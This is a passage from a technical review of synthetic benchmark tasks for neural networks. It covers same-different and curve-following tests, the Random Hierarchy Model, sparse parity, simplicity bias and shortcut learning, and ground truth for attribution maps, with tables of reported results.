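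| Arrows | The direction of the heads | 0.7 or less | Clearly below 95% |
| Lines | The side on which the parts join | 0.7 or less | Lowest, but above chance |

In the three sets that stayed hard (arrows, lines and scrambled), the two shapes in a "different" image have the same parts in a different arrangement. In most other sets, the two shapes are unrelated, so a rough comparison is enough. A network that only compares the parts would label the rearranged shapes the same, which is also the error Puebla and Bowers saw most often on their four extra sets. This suggests that the networks learned to compare shapes, but not precisely enough. It can't be the whole explanation, because a network tested on one of these three sets had trained on the other two.

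In the scrambled set, only the "different" images contain a broken-up shape, so a network can solve the task by detecting it, without comparing shapes. This may be why an ordinary two-layer CNN reached 99% on this set after training on all ten kinds. Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation, that the scrambled and lines sets contain only straight lines at right angles, which shallow networks pick up easily.

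The comparison with earlier work is less direct because the meta-learning network adapts to a few labelled images of the same kind of shape as the query before it answers. The networks tested by Puebla and Bowers had no labelled examples of the new kind. Gupta and colleagues' two conditions also differed in learning rate, although they describe the training algorithm as the only difference. Ordinary training used a rate of 0.001, while the main updates in meta-learning used 0.0001. The higher rate may have contributed to the failures, especially since Ricci and colleagues had used the lower one. Even so, a six-layer CNN without pretraining can clearly handle more than the 2018 results suggested.

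### Pretraining with captions

Networks pretrained on many images can also transfer the relation. Tartaglini and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between every pair of patches. They started both networks from random weights, ImageNet weights, or the weights of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

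They then retrained all layers on one of four sets of image pairs and tested the networks on all four. The table gives the median per cent accuracy over five runs for networks that started from CLIP.

| Network and training images | Outlines | Handwritten characters | Textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, outlines | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50, photographed objects | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
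| Vision transformer, outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Vision transformer, photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

After training on outlines, the transformer was at least 96% accurate on every other set. Transfer in the opposite direction failed completely. A network trained on photographed objects can compare their colours and textures, which don't help with plain outlines. The networks trained on outlines had to compare shapes, which photographs also contain.

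Most of the ability seems to come from pretraining. Even with CLIP's weights frozen, a linear classifier on its output reached 80% to 100% accuracy on new objects from the set it had trained on. ResNet-50 also transferred fairly well after the same kind of pretraining, so the ability is not unique to transformers. But one of the transformer's five runs on outlines transferred much worse than the others, so success still depended partly on chance.

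These tests are easier in one respect than those of Puebla and Bowers, because a "different" image shows two separate objects rather than the same parts rearranged. The transformer's high scores therefore do not show that it would have solved the arrow or line tests.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) examined the internal processing of vision transformers trained on same-different tasks. Some of them worked in two stages, first forming separate representations of the objects and then comparing them. The more cleanly a network separated the objects, the better it tended to generalise. A network could fail at either stage, which fits Puebla and Bowers's finding that separating the shapes in advance helps but isn't enough.

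### Following a curve

Pathfinder tests another relation, whether two dots lie on the same curve. A network can't answer from the areas around the dots alone, because it has to follow the curve between them. The task became widely known through Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks for comparing networks that process long sequences.

In this version, the network receives the image as a single row of pixels. A Pathfinder image has 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 grid, so two pixels that touch vertically are 32 steps apart in the sequence. A harder version called PathX has 16,384 pixels, which puts vertical neighbours 128 steps apart. The network has to learn the two-dimensional layout, so failure on this version is weak evidence about CNNs, which have the layout built in.

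The early results were poor. The original Transformer scored 71.4% on Pathfinder, and it stayed at chance on PathX, as did seven variants of it. This encouraged researchers to design new architectures for long sequences, including S4. S4 reads the pixels *u*<sub>n</sub> in order and updates an internal state *x*<sub>n</sub>:

*x*<sub>n</sub> = *A* *x*<sub>n−1</sub> + *B* *u*<sub>n</sub>, with output *y*<sub>n</sub> = *C* *x*<sub>n</sub>

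The influence of a pixel *k* steps back is *CA*<sup>k</sup>*B*. If *A* were the single number 0.9, the influence of a pixel 128 steps back would be multiplied by 0.9<sup>128</sup>, or about one millionth. With 0.99, the factor would be about 0.28. S4 starts from values chosen to make this influence fade slowly, which helps it connect distant pixels.

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) showed that much of S4's advantage over Transformers came from how earlier researchers had trained the Transformers. Before training each network on the labels, they hid half the pixels in the same training images and trained the network to fill them in. This "self-pretraining" requires no extra data. They tested it on Transformers of the original size, on larger ones with a newer position encoding, and on S4.

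| Network | Training | Pathfinder (%) | PathX (%) | PathX-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | From scratch | 71.4 | Chance | – |
| Original Transformer | Self-pretrained | 88.5 | 87.7 | – |
| Larger Transformer | From scratch | 76.6 | 84.7 | – |
| Larger Transformer | Self-pretrained | 94.2 | 93.0 | – |
| S4 | From scratch | 94.2 | 96.4 | 67.8 |
| S4 | Self-pretrained | 94.9 | 96.9 | 87.1 |

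Self-pretraining shrank the gap between the larger Transformer and S4 from 17.6 to 0.8 points on Pathfinder, and from 11.6 to 4.0 on PathX. It also raised S4's score by almost 20 points on PathX-256, a version with 65,536 pixels that a Transformer would have needed too much compute to run on.

The larger Transformer reached 84.7% on PathX without pretraining, so the original Transformer failed partly because of its size or position encoding. Longer training probably does not explain the improvement from self-pretraining. Amos and colleagues trained the comparison networks until they stopped improving, and still found large gains from self-pretraining when both methods used equal computation.

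A likely reason is that missing pixels provide much more feedback than labels. Each Pathfinder image has only one label, but hiding half its pixels gives the network 512 values to predict. To predict them, the network has to learn which pixels are neighbours and how curves continue, and following a curve from one dot to the other requires the same knowledge. Networks that predict every cell of an automaton also get more feedback than those that receive one label per image.

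Pretraining on unrelated data helped much less. A small language model pretrained on text reached 80.1% on Pathfinder, compared with 74.3% when trained from random weights, and stayed at chance on PathX. Pretraining on the task's own images also made most of S4's special design unnecessary, and a much simpler network of the same type gave competitive results.

### Multimodal models

All these networks were trained specifically for the task. Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, have to apply general abilities instead. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested three of these abilities with generated images: comparing objects, jumping from one place to another to collect evidence, and following a continuous line.

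Most of the models failed all three tests. On line tracing, nearly all beat chance, but crossings between the lines made no significant difference to most models' scores. Crossings should affect the score of a model that follows the lines, so these models probably relied on rough cues such as colour and position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly followed the expected pattern of difficulty, but their accuracy was still very poor. They may have traced the lines badly or guessed better, and the test could not distinguish between the two.

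These models date from 2025, so their scores are not a reliable guide to the strongest current models. The problem persisted into 2026, when *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* diagnosed failures at following paths.

*ReSynth* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the weakness to a lack of suitable training data. It studies relations between separate images, such as two views of one object or a scene before and after a change. Photo collections contain few groups of images with a known relation, so the researchers generated them. They then used reinforcement learning to train two open models on about 440,000 questions about the generated images, with no real images.

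After training on generated relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on three existing tests rose by 17.7 points, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 6.1. Neither model became broadly worse at single-image tests, and Qwen3-VL-8B improved on all four. These gains show that such training can improve performance on tests the researchers did not build. It is unclear from these results whether the models also became better at matching two shapes or following a line within one image.

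## What predicts how hard a synthetic task will be?

The experiments on automata and same-different tasks measured difficulty by training networks until they failed. Calculating difficulty beforehand would make failures easier to interpret, because a network that fails a task it should be able to learn probably has a training problem, whereas failure on a provably hard task is expected. Such calculations are possible for two synthetic tasks. Researchers can estimate how many training examples a network needs for the Random Hierarchy Model and how many training steps it needs for sparse parity.

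### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues built this model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to imitate objects made of parts, which are themselves made of smaller parts. A program expands a class label into a row of *s* symbols, then expands each of those into *s* simpler symbols, and so on for *L* levels. It picks each expansion at random from *m* equivalent options. The network receives only the bottom row and must name the class. No two symbols share an expansion, so every bottom row has exactly one correct label.

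Here is a small example with two classes, two levels, two symbols per expansion and two spellings each:

- Class 1 expands into PQ or RP, and class 2 into QR or PR.
- P expands into ab or ca, Q into bb or ac, and R into ba or cc.

The program might expand class 1 like this:

```
       class 1
       /     \
      R       P
     / \     / \
    c   c   a   b
```

The network would then receive the row ccab. There are two ways to expand the class and two ways to expand each of the two resulting symbols, so each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rows.

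In general, the bottom row has *d* = *s*<sup>*L*</sup> symbols. With *n*<sub>c</sub> classes, the number of possible rows is *n*<sub>c</sub> × *m*<sup>(*d*−1)/(*s*−1)</sup>. The program picks the spellings at random before training and keeps them fixed.

### How many examples a network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes. If a network had more layers than the hierarchy had levels, its test error stayed high up to a certain number of examples and then fell quickly. They recorded the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For CNNs, this number closely followed

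*P*\* ≈ *n*<sub>c</sub> *m*<sup>*L*</sup>

Deep networks without convolutional layers gave similar results. Networks with only one hidden layer did far worse, needing a fixed share of all possible rows just to cut the error to 70% of the error rate of random guessing.

The table applies the formulas to a case with eight classes, eight symbols at each level, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2.

| Levels *L* | Symbols in the bottom row | Examples for a deep network | Possible rows |
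|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

With three levels, a deep network needs about 0.02% of the possible rows. Each further level multiplies the number of rows it needs by eight but squares the number of possible rows, so a network that needs a fixed share of the possible rows soon needs too many to train on.

### Why grouping the spellings helps

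A network that treats ab and ca as the same symbol can replace each pair in the row with one symbol, which halves the row's length. Doing this at every level leads to the label. The network never receives the symbols P, Q and R, but it can find the groups by counting, because equivalent spellings occur equally often in each class. These are the counts for the first pair in the 16 rows of the small example:

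| First pair | Rows in class 1 | Rows in class 2 | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 2 | P |
| ca | 2 | 2 | P |
| bb | 0 | 2 | Q |
| ac | 0 | 2 | Q |
| ba | 2 | 0 | R |
| cc | 2 | 0 | R |

A real training set contains only some of the rows, so the counts are noisy. In the three-level case above, there are 64 different pairs, and the random choice of spellings makes a pair's frequency in a class differ from the average by about 35%. With 1,024 training examples, a given pair appears in a given position and class only twice on average, so the sampling error is about 71%, too large for the difference to show. With 4,096 examples, the average count is eight and the sampling error falls to 35%.

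For *v* symbols per level, the relative size of the real differences is about (*m*<sup>*L*</sup>/*mv*)<sup>−1/2</sup>, and the sampling error is about (*P*/*n*<sub>c</sub>*mv*)<sup>−1/2</sup>. The two are equal when *P* = *n*<sub>c</sub>*m*<sup>*L*</sup>, so the formula gives the point where counting starts to work.

Cagnetta and colleagues also checked that trained networks group the spellings. They swapped pairs in the input for equivalent ones and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. From the second layer on, the swaps stopped affecting this activity at about the training-set size where the test error fell.

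They then chose spellings so that every pair occurred equally often in every class, so counting pairs could not help identify the class. The number of classes, spellings and levels stayed the same, so the formula would predict the same difficulty. But deep CNNs remained close to chance even when trained on more than 90% of all possible rows. A hierarchy therefore makes a task learnable only if its parts also carry some information about the label on their own.

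*Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) proves a related result for hierarchies with independent inputs. It studies how often the label stays the same when some of the inputs change at random. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of being redrawn. If each step takes a majority vote of three values, the old and new labels still have a correlation of about 0.55 after five levels. If each step takes the parity of two values, the correlation is only 0.03, so a network gains little from getting most of the inputs right.

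Li and Mossel give a lower bound on the training effort required by a form of gradient descent with added noise. In general, the bound grows as a power of the input length. It grows faster than any power if no step in the task is correlated with its individual inputs, as with parity.

### A proof and some variations

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly *m*<sup>*L*</sup> examples, ignoring smaller factors. They train one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from just the first group of symbols at its level. This training makes the layer give equivalent spellings nearly the same output, and the next layer builds on that output.

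The proof assumes that spellings of different symbols lead to noticeably different label probabilities. It also assumes that the network's layout matches the hierarchy and that the network is trained one layer at a time, which is unusual for CNNs. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still supported only by experiments and informal arguments.

The formula also depends on the type of training. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks lost their advantage when their internal features barely changed during training. The type of training mattered in a similar way for the networks without convolutional layers that learned the same-different task.

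Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blank positions to the model so that, as in a picture, the informative symbols can shift slightly without changing the label. With *s*<sub>0</sub> blanks per informative symbol, a CNN needed about (*s*<sub>0</sub> + 1)² times as many examples as without blanks, and a network that learned separate filters for each position needed about (*s*<sub>0</sub> + 1)<sup>*L*</sup> times as many. With three blanks and three levels, these factors are 16 and 64.

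In the original model, all spellings of a symbol are equally common, whereas in pictures and language some are much rarer than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives the *k*th most common spelling a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(1+*a*)</sup>. After a long initial phase, whose length depends on the hierarchy, the error then falls in proportion to *P*<sup>−*a*/(1+*a*)</sup>, where *P* is the number of training examples, instead of dropping sharply at one point. If *a* = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples, so no single number of examples describes the difficulty.

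An algorithm can also group spellings without the class labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyses one that groups them by the contexts they occur in, replaces each spelling with its group's name, and repeats this one level up.

Cagnetta and colleagues applied the original formula to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 spellings per symbol, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody can count the levels or spellings in a photograph, and a range this wide could easily match by chance.

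### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, a version of the parity task described earlier, the label depends on whether *k* hidden positions among *n* random bits contain an odd number of ones. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used it to study a task that needs little data but a lot of computation. With *n* = 30 and *k* = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets of positions. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so slightly more than 12 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. A network with only *k* hidden ReLU units can compute the label.

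Training is hard because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. If the hidden positions are 4, 9 and 17, a guess of 4, 9 and 18 gives the right label exactly half the time, and so does a guess with all three positions wrong. An algorithm that relies on noisy averages over the data therefore needs on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> measurements. Similarly, gradient descent with a fixed amount of noise needs a number of steps that grows at least as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, whatever the network. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, avoids this limit and finds the positions quickly if all the labels are correct.

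Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on inputs of *n* = 10, 20 and 30 bits with *k* = 2, 3 and 4 hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every kind learned every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n*<sup>*αk*</sup>, where *α* depends on the network. If *α* = 1, going from 10 to 30 bits takes 9 times as many steps for *k* = 2 and 81 times as many for *k* = 4. The growth became steeper on longer inputs, so tests on short inputs can underestimate how hard the task is on long ones.

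Accuracy usually stayed at chance for most of a run and then jumped, but the network was making progress from the start. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. Progress was possible because the gradient is slightly different for the hidden positions than for the others. For a simple unit with equal starting weights, the difference is about *n*<sup>−(*k*−1)/2</sup>. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the difference takes about *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> examples. The formula for the Random Hierarchy Model comes from the same comparison of signal and noise.

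Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved, which changed steadily while accuracy did not. With small training sets, some networks first memorised the examples and began to do well on new ones only much later.

Parity also shows a limit of training one layer at a time, the method used in Ren and colleagues' proof. Barak and colleagues found that a deep network learned parity almost perfectly when all its layers were trained together, but could not do better than chance when they were trained separately.

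The lower limit on training steps shows only that every algorithm fails on some set of positions. It does not explain why networks also struggle with one particular set, such as all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closed this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by proving that gradient descent with small random disturbances fails on any fixed parity above a minimum size. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that small batches and carefully chosen starting weights can make parities learnable, because the training is different.

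According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), any type of network that can represent all parities has some targets that gradient descent on the full dataset cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. Most other targets may still be easy to learn.

### How the measures compare

Table size, used for automata, and image variability, used for same-different tasks, are easier to calculate than either theory's prediction but less informative about what a network needs. Each of the four measures can also give the same value to tasks of very different difficulty.

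| Measure | What it predicts | Same value, different difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *n*<sub>c</sub>*m*<sup>*L*</sup> | Number of examples a deep network needs | Random spellings, and spellings spread evenly over the classes |
| *n* to a power proportional to *k* | Number of gradient steps for parity | Parity of *k* hidden bits, and a majority vote of the same bits |
| Table size, as *S* | Where CNNs start to fail on random automata | A random rule, and a rule that copies each cell |
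| Image variability | No formula for examples or steps | Same-different and arrangement labels on the same images |

Majority vote is easier to learn than parity because each hidden bit on its own helps predict the answer. With three hidden bits, each one agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so a network can find them separately. To predict the difficulty of a new task, a designer should therefore calculate how much a partial solution improves on guessing, as well as count the possible inputs or rules.

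Lei and colleagues acknowledge that latent space entropy may not be the only factor, and that rules with *S* below 10 are probably not all equally learnable. For example, a rule that sets each cell to the parity of 11 neighbouring cells has 2,048 table entries and *S* = 7.62, like a random rule on the same cells. A network could recognise the parity rule's images from a parity of only four cells, two in each row. This is because two neighbouring updates share ten of their 11 cells, so adding the two results cancels the shared cells and leaves only the two at the ends. We can't infer this shortcut from the table size or the number of cells in the rule. If we consider only single updates, the rule looks harder than a random one, because no ten of the cells give any clue about the update.

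*CellARC* (2025), a newer automata benchmark, has separate settings for the number of states, the neighbourhood size and the family of rules. It also controls Langton's lambda (the share of table entries that do not lead to a chosen resting state) and measures how varied the resulting cells are. These settings can distinguish rules whose tables are the same size.

Image variability is the weakest predictor of the four. In the experiments of Ricci and colleagues, wider images made the same-different task harder but larger patterns did not, although both increase variability. This may be because the task is closer to parity when the patterns are small. If the patterns were one pixel wide, the label would be the parity of two pixels. In larger patterns, every pair of corresponding pixels matches in a "same" image, but only about half match in a "different" one, so a network can detect a mismatch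 at more places. Widening the image instead increases the number of places the network has to search.

Tomasini and Wyart's results suggest that movement need not make a task much harder for a CNN. However, their symbols move only within small regions, while the patterns in the same-different task can be anywhere in the image, so their formula doesn't directly apply to that task.

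## Which pattern does a network learn when several predict the label?

The measures of difficulty above apply to one pattern at a time, but images often contain several patterns that predict the label. If a network relies on one that the task was not meant to test, it has learned a shortcut. Shortcuts are hard to study in photographs because the same pattern may be more reliable, easier to learn and larger than the others. With a generator, researchers can make two patterns predict the label perfectly and then change only the difficulty or the area of one. They can also break one pattern in the test images to see which one the network relies on.

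### How small can the pattern be?

When Lei and colleagues shuffled everything outside a central square of each automaton image, GoogleNet needed a far smaller square for easy rules (*S* = 2.08) than for harder ones (*S* = 7.62).

The number of updates inside the square may explain why. A square that covers 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide. For a rule with two neighbours, it contains about 420 complete updates, or more than 50 for each of the eight table entries. For a rule with ten neighbours, it contains about 250, so at most an eighth of the table's 2,048 entries can appear in it. A network that has learned part of the larger table would have few updates to check.

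A small pattern with a simple rule, like the cross on the x-rays described earlier, can therefore be enough. However, the intact square was always in the centre, and a pattern whose position varies between images might need to be larger.

### Two automata in one image

To study competition between patterns, Lei and colleagues filled the left part of each image with one automaton and the right part with another. They left both parts intact in the positive images and shuffled each part separately in the negative controls, so either part was enough to give the right answer. The two automata split the image evenly in one version and 80% to 20% in the other.

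They used 18 values of *S*, in increasing order for the left part and decreasing order for the right. This gives nine pairs of values, each in both arrangements:

| *S* of easier rule | *S* of harder rule |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | 18.02 |
| 4.83 | 16.48 |
| 5.38 | 15.25 |
| 5.49 | 14.28 |
| 6.93 | 12.08 |
| 7.69 | 11.78 |
| 8.05 | 11.27 |
| 9.01 | 10.40 |
| 9.70 | 9.89 |

GoogleNet's accuracy stayed close to the level expected from the easier rule alone, whichever side that rule was on and however much of the image it covered. The results were similar for VGG19 and ResNet18, and for networks trained on images split into top and bottom. Lei and colleagues concluded that the simplest strongly predictive patterns are "unavoidable attractors" of training. They suggested that this explains reports of texture bias in CNNs, since a texture involves fewer pixels than a shape.

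The pairs in the table weaken this conclusion. The harder rule always has an *S* of at least 9.89, which is about where the networks began to fail even when a rule filled the whole image. In most pairs, the network could probably learn only one rule well. Its success shows that it can learn one part of the image when another part is unlearnable, but not that it would use the easier of two learnable rules. A pair with *S* values of 3.47 and 6.93, for example, would have tested that.

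Lei and colleagues also inferred which rule the network used from its overall accuracy. They report no test on images with one part intact and the other shuffled, which would have shown directly which part determined the answer.

When the two rules were about equally hard, GoogleNet did worse than expected from the easier rule alone, especially if that rule covered the smaller part of the image. This may be because each rule had less area. A rule with *S* = 9.70 has about 16,000 table entries, and each appears about three times in a full image, 1.5 times in half an image and 0.6 times in a fifth. In the shuffling experiment, a smaller area also reduced accuracy most for hard rules. This explanation assumes that the expected accuracy came from rules that filled the whole image, which the paper does not make clear.

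### When the network could learn both

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made sure that networks could learn the harder pattern. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Many researchers think it explains why large networks do well on new data, but Shah and colleagues wanted to know what harm it does.

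Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR10. Images in one class combined a zero with a car, and images in the other combined a one with a truck. GoogleNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. After training on the combined images, it and three other CNNs reached 100% accuracy, but they used only the digits. Shah and colleagues established this by replacing either the digit or the photograph in each test image with the one from a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs had almost no effect on the outputs, whereas replacing the digits mixed up the outputs for the two classes.

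It is hard to measure how much simpler a digit is than a truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general definition, which is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images like these. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

Shah and colleagues also built a version in which they could measure simplicity, using lists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 is also enough to determine the class, but the classes alternate along it in five bands, so a rule based on it needs four thresholds. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the number with one threshold. Without that number, networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy from the same amount of data. In a test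 with 249 banded numbers, a wide network still used none of them.

Networks relied on the simple number even when it was less reliable than the others. Shah and colleagues made a tenth of its values uninformative, so it predicted the class 95% of the time. The other numbers, now with seven bands each, still predicted the class perfectly. Six networks scored between 94% and 95% on the test data, and randomising the simple number reduced their accuracy to chance. They had scored over 98% on the training data, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

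This is probably partly because learning an easy pattern leaves little error to drive further learning. With the usual classification loss, the size of the gradient at the output is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At the start of training on two classes, *p* is about 0.5. Once the easy pattern has raised *p* to 0.99, the gradient is 50 times smaller, so the network makes very slow progress on a pattern that takes many steps to learn.

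### Predictivity and availability

How easily a network learns a pattern depends on the network as well as the pattern. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They made two of these features predict the label perfectly, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then used a linear classifier to recover each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in networks with random weights, so a test that takes little compute may indicate before training which feature a network will use. Training sometimes made the less recoverable feature even harder to recover, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

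Texture came last here, but many researchers have reported that CNNs trained on photographs favour texture over shape, so neither kind of cue is always the easier one. The order of learning may also matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports follow-up experiments with similar images and, as its title indicates, several influences besides complexity.

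A classifier may be able to recover a feature from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that feature. Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which features a network uses, with lists of 32 binary digits as inputs. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature, based on parity, that matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. It had only 256 training examples, though, and a larger set might have changed the result.

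Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often combined:

- **Predictivity** is how often a feature by itself gives the correct label.
- **Availability** is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

The generator draws two numbers, or features, for each example, and the sign of each feature matches the label with a chosen probability. It then combines the two features into a list of 100 numbers. It can make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before combining them, or less available by first passing it through layers of a random network.

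If the features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies somewhat on the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available, less predictive feature, minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and one of their networks had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew as they added layers. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce it.

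They also drew images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each object showing the value of one feature. ResNet18 relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger than the square, even if the square predicted the label better. Size mattered less in the automaton images, where the network learned the easier rule even when it covered a small part of the image. These results are compatible because colour is about equally easy to detect in a circle and a square, which left size as the main remaining difference.

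For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive a formula in which the feature with the larger product *aμ* has more influence. Here *a* is the factor that sets a feature's availability, and *μ* increases with its predictivity. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to *μ* = 1.28 and *μ* = 1.04, so the 85% feature should have more influence than the 90% feature once it is about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives which feature has more influence but not how much more, so the network's bias could be slight.

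Availability is harder to isolate when researchers have to measure it in a network instead of setting it in a generator. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut became more predictive.

### Are shortcuts unavoidable?

The experiments with ordinary training show that shortcut bias is common, but they don't show that it is inevitable. Hermann and colleagues call it an "inevitable consequence" of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer and uses an approximation in which training barely changes the network's internal features. Results on same-different tasks and on the Random Hierarchy Model changed considerably when training did alter those features.

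Lei and colleagues also tested their claim only under narrow conditions. The two patterns agreed in every training image. As in their other experiments, the researchers used a single training setup and did not try adversarial training or vision transformers.

Other experiments give little reason to expect either of these to be enough. When Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training on their lists of numbers, the networks still used none of the complex features. Combining several independently trained networks did not help either. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes Transformers with a simplicity bias so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the models failed to learn.

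If two patterns always agree, however, the training data doesn't show which one the designer intended, and a network that uses only the easier one makes no mistakes. The most direct remedy is to change the data. For the automata, this could mean adding images in which only the easier part is intact and labelling them as negative. Training on the repainted photographs described earlier worked similarly, because texture no longer predicted the class.

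Simply adding more images of the same kind helps in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when it will by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the number of extra bits per label caused by imperfect predictions. Suppose a simple rule has *L* = 100 and *D* = 0.2, and a complex one has *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 0. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule is cheaper (300 bits versus 1,000). Above 4,500 examples, the complex rule becomes cheaper.

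Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. Colour was a simpler guide to the label than the digit's shape, but a less reliable one. Networks relied on colour when training data were scarce and switched to shape as the training set grew. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the images had complicated but highly predictive watermarks, networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and switched to the watermark shortcut at larger ones.

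If two patterns are equally predictive, *D* is the same for both, and the simpler one is preferred however large *N* is. More data alone should therefore not have changed the result for the two automata, or for the digits and photographs. With enough data, though, networks should switch from the number that was right 95% of the time to the perfectly predictive bands. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay on that task without success, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out a remedy.

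Later researchers had some success by changing the training method. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images combining digits and photographs in repeated rounds, using a method that restricts how the weights can change. Networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs, even though the digits were enough for the task. However, combinations of these networks did not appear to do better than combinations of normally trained networks on data outside the training distribution.

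Another option is to change what the network has to predict. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses networks that model the whole image for each class and choose the class that makes the image and label most probable. Learning an easy pattern is not enough, because the network also has to model the rest of the image. Making these classifiers larger improved their performance on data unlike the training set more than it did for ordinary classifiers.

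Researchers can also change a network's bias towards simple solutions. *Sometimes less is more* describes networks that Teney and others designed in 2025 with activation functions that favour complex solutions. Such networks could perform worse on other tasks, because simple solutions are often right. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Teney and others in which a stronger bias towards simple functions improved performance on images.

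## What counts as a correct explanation in a synthetic image?

Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a digit with a photograph. Each part revealed the class, but the networks used only the digit. A heat map that highlights the photograph would be correct if it is meant to show where the image has information about the label, but wrong if it is meant to show what the network used. People who test attribution methods have to choose one of these definitions, and they don't all choose the same one.

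### Two kinds of ground truth

Ground truth about the data consists of the pixels that carry information about the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an input as important if it is statistically dependent on the label, meaning that its distribution differs between classes. Researchers can work out which inputs are important from the generator before they train any network. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) takes this approach with images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds, using the pixels of the figures as the ground truth.

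Ground truth about the network is the set of pixels that affect a particular trained network's output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this definition. Under this definition, a map that highlights a misleading cue is correct if the network relies on that cue, and two networks trained on the same images can have different ground truths.

A network can ignore some of the informative pixels in an image. In the simplest XAI-TRIS task, each image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right. A network could get every answer right by checking only the top left, because an image without a T there must have an L. Clark and colleagues count both places as ground truth, but accept that it is just as correct for a network to use only some of these pixels.

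The two can also differ because a network uses pixels that carry no information about the label. Even the best possible model sometimes has to use such pixels.

### How an uninformative input can help

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a very small example. A signal *s* is 1 or −1, and the task is to recover it from two inputs:

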